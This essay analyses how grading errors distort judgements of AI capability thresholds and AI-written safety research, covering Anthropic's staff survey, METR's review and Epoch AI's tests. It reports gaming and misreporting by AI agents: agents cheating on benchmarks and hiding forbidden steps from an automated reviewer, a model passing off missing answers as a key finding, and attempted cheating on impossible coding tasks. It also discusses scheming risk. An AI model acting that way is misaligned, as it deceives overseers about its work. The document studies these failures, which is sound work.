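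Reviewers may also tolerate more risk when a project needs few resources. An experiment on a language model can take a few weeks, and it usually produces some result. The medical reviewers were choosing ideas for a second round with $1 million in research grants, and the work concerned patients. None of these studies varied the resources a project needed, so they can't separate the effect of resources from that of the field.

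### From junior colleagues to superhuman systems

None of the reviewers in these studies judged work by people far more capable than themselves. At the medical school, the reviewers had published about ten times as many papers as the applicants, so the novelty penalty there can't have come from the applicants being more capable. Experts may mark down unusual work even when its authors are their juniors, and a superhuman system's work would presumably be unusual more often.

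AI proposals can also do badly without being unusual. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals in the selection of projects for a research fellowship, having picked them from 40 that a model had written. Nobody noticed that an AI system was the author. One proposal came last, and the other came 37th out of 74. One can't tell from the rankings alone whether the selectors rejected a poor idea or missed a good one.

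The reviewers' reason for caution carries over best. The record of people's highly novel ideas may justify distrusting such ideas, as it did among Go professionals before 2016, but the same distrust would be a mistake with a system that had a better record. Suppose that 80% of a new system's highly novel proposals would succeed, while reviewers still expect 20%, as in the earlier example. They would again reject all 100 proposals, but 80 of those rejections would be wrong instead of 20, and the net bias would grow from −20 points to −80.

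Reviewers could discover such a mistake without understanding a single proposal. If they carried out ten of the rejected proposals, chosen at random, they would expect about two to succeed and see about eight succeed. At 100 hours each, as in the study by Si and colleagues, that would take 1,000 hours. Novel papers can take a long time to be recognized, so the correction might also be slow if reviewers wait for the scientific community to make it.

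## Judging whether AI can automate AI research, and judging the safety research it writes

To find out whether a model can automate AI research, a developer has to compare what the model can do with what its own staff do over months, which is a broader judgment than reviewing a single research proposal. Anthropic treats the ability to automate AI research as a dangerous capability because it could greatly speed up AI progress. In early 2026, the company's threshold for this capability was being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

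### From automated tests to a staff survey

Anthropic had set threshold scores on automated tests that would let it rule out a model's ability to automate AI research. The tasks included making low-level code run faster, forecasting time series, training a language model and writing a compiler. A model that scores far below the thresholds clearly can't replace a researcher, but one that scores above them still might not be able to, because the tasks are short and a researcher also has to keep a long project on course and work with colleagues.

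Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the thresholds, so the tests could no longer rule out the capability. Anthropic relied instead on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the tools expected in the near future. It also repeated the previous model card's warning that confidently ruling out such capabilities "is becoming increasingly difficult".

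If Anthropic had treated a pass on the automated tests as proof of the capability, the likely error would have been a false alarm. Relying on staff opinion carries more risk of false reassurance, because people may overlook or discount what a model can do. The risk therefore shifted toward false reassurance, as the hypothesis predicts, but this happened because Anthropic changed the grader, not because the same graders fell behind.

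The automated tests could also overstate or understate a model's ability. Anthropic counted the highest score that any version of the model reached during training, which is cautious but favours lucky results, as picking the best of 16 programs did in Zhou's experiment. A model uses tools and organises its work through software called a scaffold, and in the code-speed test Opus 4.6 more than doubled its performance with an experimental one. An assessor with only the standard scaffold would have measured less than half of that performance, even with no grading mistakes. Some of the survey's respondents thought that a powerful enough scaffold might already take Opus 4.6 over the threshold.

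### What sixteen answers can show

METR, an organisation that measures what advanced AI systems can do, later examined the survey's questions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the lowest answer employees could give to the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. The survey turns a probability into a yes or a no, as the grant reviewers do when they reject every project with a 20% chance of success. Sixteen people who each saw a substantial risk could therefore all have answered no. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

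Five of the 16 employees didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, so only 15 employees put the chance below 50%. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

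Contacting only the employees whose answers implied danger can remove false acceptances but not false rejections. The TheoPhysEval physicists did the reverse when they rechecked only the answers marked wrong. If each employee had a 5% chance of misreading the question, five or more of the 16 would misread it in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. So either the question confused many people, which makes the other 11 answers doubtful too, or several employees really did think the model was close to the threshold.

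The wording may have pushed the answers towards reassurance, because the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, a view it formed while running randomised trials with software developers.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It based this on its own tests and on the months the model had been public without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support that conclusion. It also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a large acceleration. If AI systems carried out all the experiments while people still chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously even though every employee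 could truthfully answer that the model couldn't replace them.

### How Anthropic judged its later models

In April, Anthropic surveyed its staff again about Claude Mythos Preview and added examples of where the model fell short of its researchers and engineers. METR had counted similar examples for Opus 4.6 as meaningful evidence, and readers can check such examples. But a collection of the model's mistakes can only support the conclusion that the model falls short. Human researchers make mistakes too, and a few well-chosen ones could make a competent researcher look unfit for the job. A fair comparison would need random samples of both the model's work and the humans' work.

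By June, Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers and on the expected trend of improvement. In September, Anthropic concluded much the same about Claude Mythos 5.1, and added that the model was speeding up AI research inside the company in line with current trends. METR's testing was consistent with both assessments.

The trend is a useful check because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a particular piece of work. But a model can stay on trend and still cross the threshold, since a steadily rising capability will eventually pass any fixed level.

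Anthropic could judge its less capable models by comparing them with its most capable one. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 didn't cross the threshold because the model scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. Tests that can no longer rule out a capability can still rank models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 make similar comparisons with the company's most capable models. If Anthropic were wrong about its most capable model, it would therefore also lose its grounds for clearing the weaker ones.

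Researchers can measure how much faster people work with a model instead of relying on opinion. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The script's running time doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the models. The pilot measures the partial acceleration that Anthropic's survey question left out, but it covers one well-defined task and compares the models only with each other, so it can't show whether either could do a researcher's whole job.

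### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI tried models on a wider range of its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect from employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one of its failures, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A grader who read only the write-up could easily have accepted that finding.

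In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

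These results come from an outside organisation and support Anthropic's view that models can't yet replace researchers. But the choice of tasks may slightly understate progress. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. That makes sense for finding out what people still have to do, but the average on the remaining tasks will rise more slowly than the average on a fixed set would.

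Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer that used such a model to compare AI work with its staff's would therefore overestimate how close the model was to replacing them. Hand grading avoids this bias but takes far more of the staff's time.

### When one success is enough to raise concern

The error rates of the graders don't by themselves determine which way the final conclusion errs. The rule that combines their verdicts matters as well. Suppose assessors give a model 20 research tasks and treat one success as reason for concern. The model fails all 20, and the graders wrongly accept 5% of failures, each independently of the others. The chance that they accept at least one is

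1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Now suppose the model succeeds on ten of the tasks but the graders reject half of all correct work. The chance they reject all ten successes is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Under this rule, false alarms are common and false reassurance is very rare, even though the graders' false rejection rate is ten times their false acceptance rate.

This protection depends on the errors being independent. If the model solves all ten tasks by the same unfamiliar method, graders who can't follow the method will reject all ten. A false rejection rate of 50% might then mean that the graders fail to recognise half of all methods, and the chance of missing every success would be 50%. Shared errors make false alarms less likely. If all 20 failed solutions contain the same kind of flaw, and the graders have a 5% chance of overlooking that kind, the chance of a false alarm falls from 64% to 5%.

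Assessors could instead average the results and raise concern only if the graders accept at least 40% of the solutions (eight of 20). The next table compares the two rules. Its last column ignores flawed solutions that the graders accept by mistake. Counting them would make false reassurance somewhat rarer.

| Rule | Graders' errors | False alarm when the model fails all 20 | False reassurance when the model succeeds on 10 |
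|---|---|---|---|
| One success | Independent | 64% | 0.1% |
| One success | The same every time | 5% | 50% |
| Average of 40% | Independent | Under 0.001% | 95% |
| Average of 40% | The same every time | 5% | 50% |

With independent errors, the average rule almost eliminates false alarms but nearly always misses the capable model. That model's true success rate is 50%, above the threshold, but the graders on average accept only five of its ten correct solutions, or 25% of the total. Requiring three accepted solutions would be a reasonable compromise, with a 7.5% chance of a false alarm and a 5.5% chance of false reassurance.

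Such a compromise doesn't help when the graders make the same error every time, because the capable model then has a 50% chance of going undetected whether the rule requires one success, three or eight. This matters for the hypothesis because a wide capability gap would probably cause repeated errors, since a grader who lacks the concept behind one solution also lacks it for the next. Adding tasks of the same type or graders with the same training would do little, but a result that people can check independently, or a grader with a different background, might help a lot.

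A rule that requires success on everything has the opposite weakness to the one-success rule. Hong and colleagues treat a score of 100% as the point at which Epoch AI could hand a task over, because staff would have rejected or revised every submission that scored less. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the graders wrongly mark 5% of the satisfied ones as unsatisfied. A flawless submission would then meet the standard only 36% of the time. Anthropic's threshold also requires complete automation, so small grading errors against the model could add up in the same way.

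The survey can also be read as a decision rule. If one concerned employee out of 16 had been enough to count as crossing the threshold, the first round of answers would have counted.

### Grading errors in safety research

Models that do AI research can also write safety research, where grading errors have the opposite effect. If graders wrongly accept a model's argument that a new system is safe, that system looks less dangerous than it is.

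| What people grade | They accept flawed work | They reject correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at a dangerous task | False alarm | False reassurance |
| Arguments that a system is safe | False reassurance | False alarm |

Safety research can therefore give false reassurance even when the system that wrote it is near its graders' level rather than far beyond it, because graders may accept its plausible mistakes. AI judges often accepted such mistakes in Li's study of coding agents. The same graders could at the same time overstate how dangerous a model's abilities are and how good its safety research is.

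The two grading errors also don't cancel as they do in a success rate, because rejecting a correct safety argument doesn't make an accepted flawed one safer to rely on. The judge in the first worked example accepted 30% of flawed work and rejected 10% of correct work. Suppose it reviews 100 safety arguments, 75 of them correct. Its crossover point is 75%, so it accepts 75 arguments, but 7.5 of those are flawed. If training on the judge's approval raised false acceptance to 60%, it would accept 82.5 arguments, 15 of them flawed. A developer that relied on a randomly chosen accepted argument would then have an 18% chance of relying on a flawed one.

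### The argument that reviewers will miss the errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that such errors could lead a developer to release a dangerous system even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does much of the research needed to make the next generation safe. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

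The argument begins with tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the powerful system. If people train agents on these flawed judgements, the agents' research will contain errors that the same people are likely to miss.

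Human research contains such errors too, so Bowkis and colleagues also need to show that AI agents' errors are harder to find, and they give several reasons. Training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers overlook. Some are mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer would look for, such as giving the file for a secret test of scheming a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers have less time for each paper, and the agents' later work may rest on concepts that people can't follow. In most sciences later experiments expose mistakes, but in AI safety research the developer might release the system before that happens.

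An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose assessors start with a 50% probability that a system is scheming, and each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and 50% if it is scheming. If the ten studies were independent and all gave reassuring results, the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.3%.

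But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the system is scheming. After the same ten results, the probability of scheming is about 9%, more than 30 times the earlier figure. Further studies of the same kind can barely reduce it, because almost all of the remaining probability comes from the chance that the theory is wrong. An assessor who treated the ten papers as independent would be far too confident, even if no individual paper was flawed. As with the 20 research tasks, shared errors remove most of the protection that many results seem to offer.

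Experiments support the claim about training on approval, since false acceptance rose in the studies by Wen and colleagues, by Zhou and by Wang. The other claims rest mainly on reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written safety research. They cite evidence of misbehaviour on difficult tasks, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but this evidence includes only misbehaviour that somebody caught.

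Their point about arguments that people can't follow is a weaker reason to expect false reassurance. A reviewer who can't follow an argument doesn't have to accept it, and First Proof's referees rejected ProofCouncil's undecided answer to Problem 8. If developers treated undecided safety arguments the same way, they would raise false alarms and leave good research unused. False reassurance would follow only if developers accepted such arguments by default, perhaps because the agents had been right before or because of pressure to release the next system.

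### Ten failures that a benchmark can measure

Three months later, researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley showed that AI agents can already do some safety research well when the result is measurable (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The researchers had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks.

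Chen and colleagues took several precautions against false acceptance. Agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program did the scoring. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The overall score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed half the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth would have an ordinary average of 37.5% but a geometric mean of zero. This nearly requires success on every benchmark, which suits safety research because it makes flawed methods harder to accept.

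On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in conversations where an AI auditor tried to provoke it. The agents can't have produced these improvements simply by tailoring the training to the benchmarks they could see.

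The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average.

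A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from cases in which they found cheating. The real rate may be higher, since the model that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8 and may share some of the agents' blind spots.

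In a further experiment, closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after full training scored 72%.

These results don't refute Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite the earlier paper as a reason for choosing problems that benchmarks can score, and they warn that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. But the results do show that a useful part of safety research falls outside this category. For that part, graders don't have to recognise a good idea in advance, which helps because AI judges predicted expert preferences poorly in TASTE.

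The remaining disagreement is about how much a good benchmark score proves. When agents trained a model against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests of the same failure. A developer that had seen only that benchmark would have accepted a method that didn't work. Using several benchmarks solved the problem for failures that researchers already knew how to measure. If nobody has thought to test for a failure, the agents have no score to improve, and a model could pass all ten audits and still have that failure.
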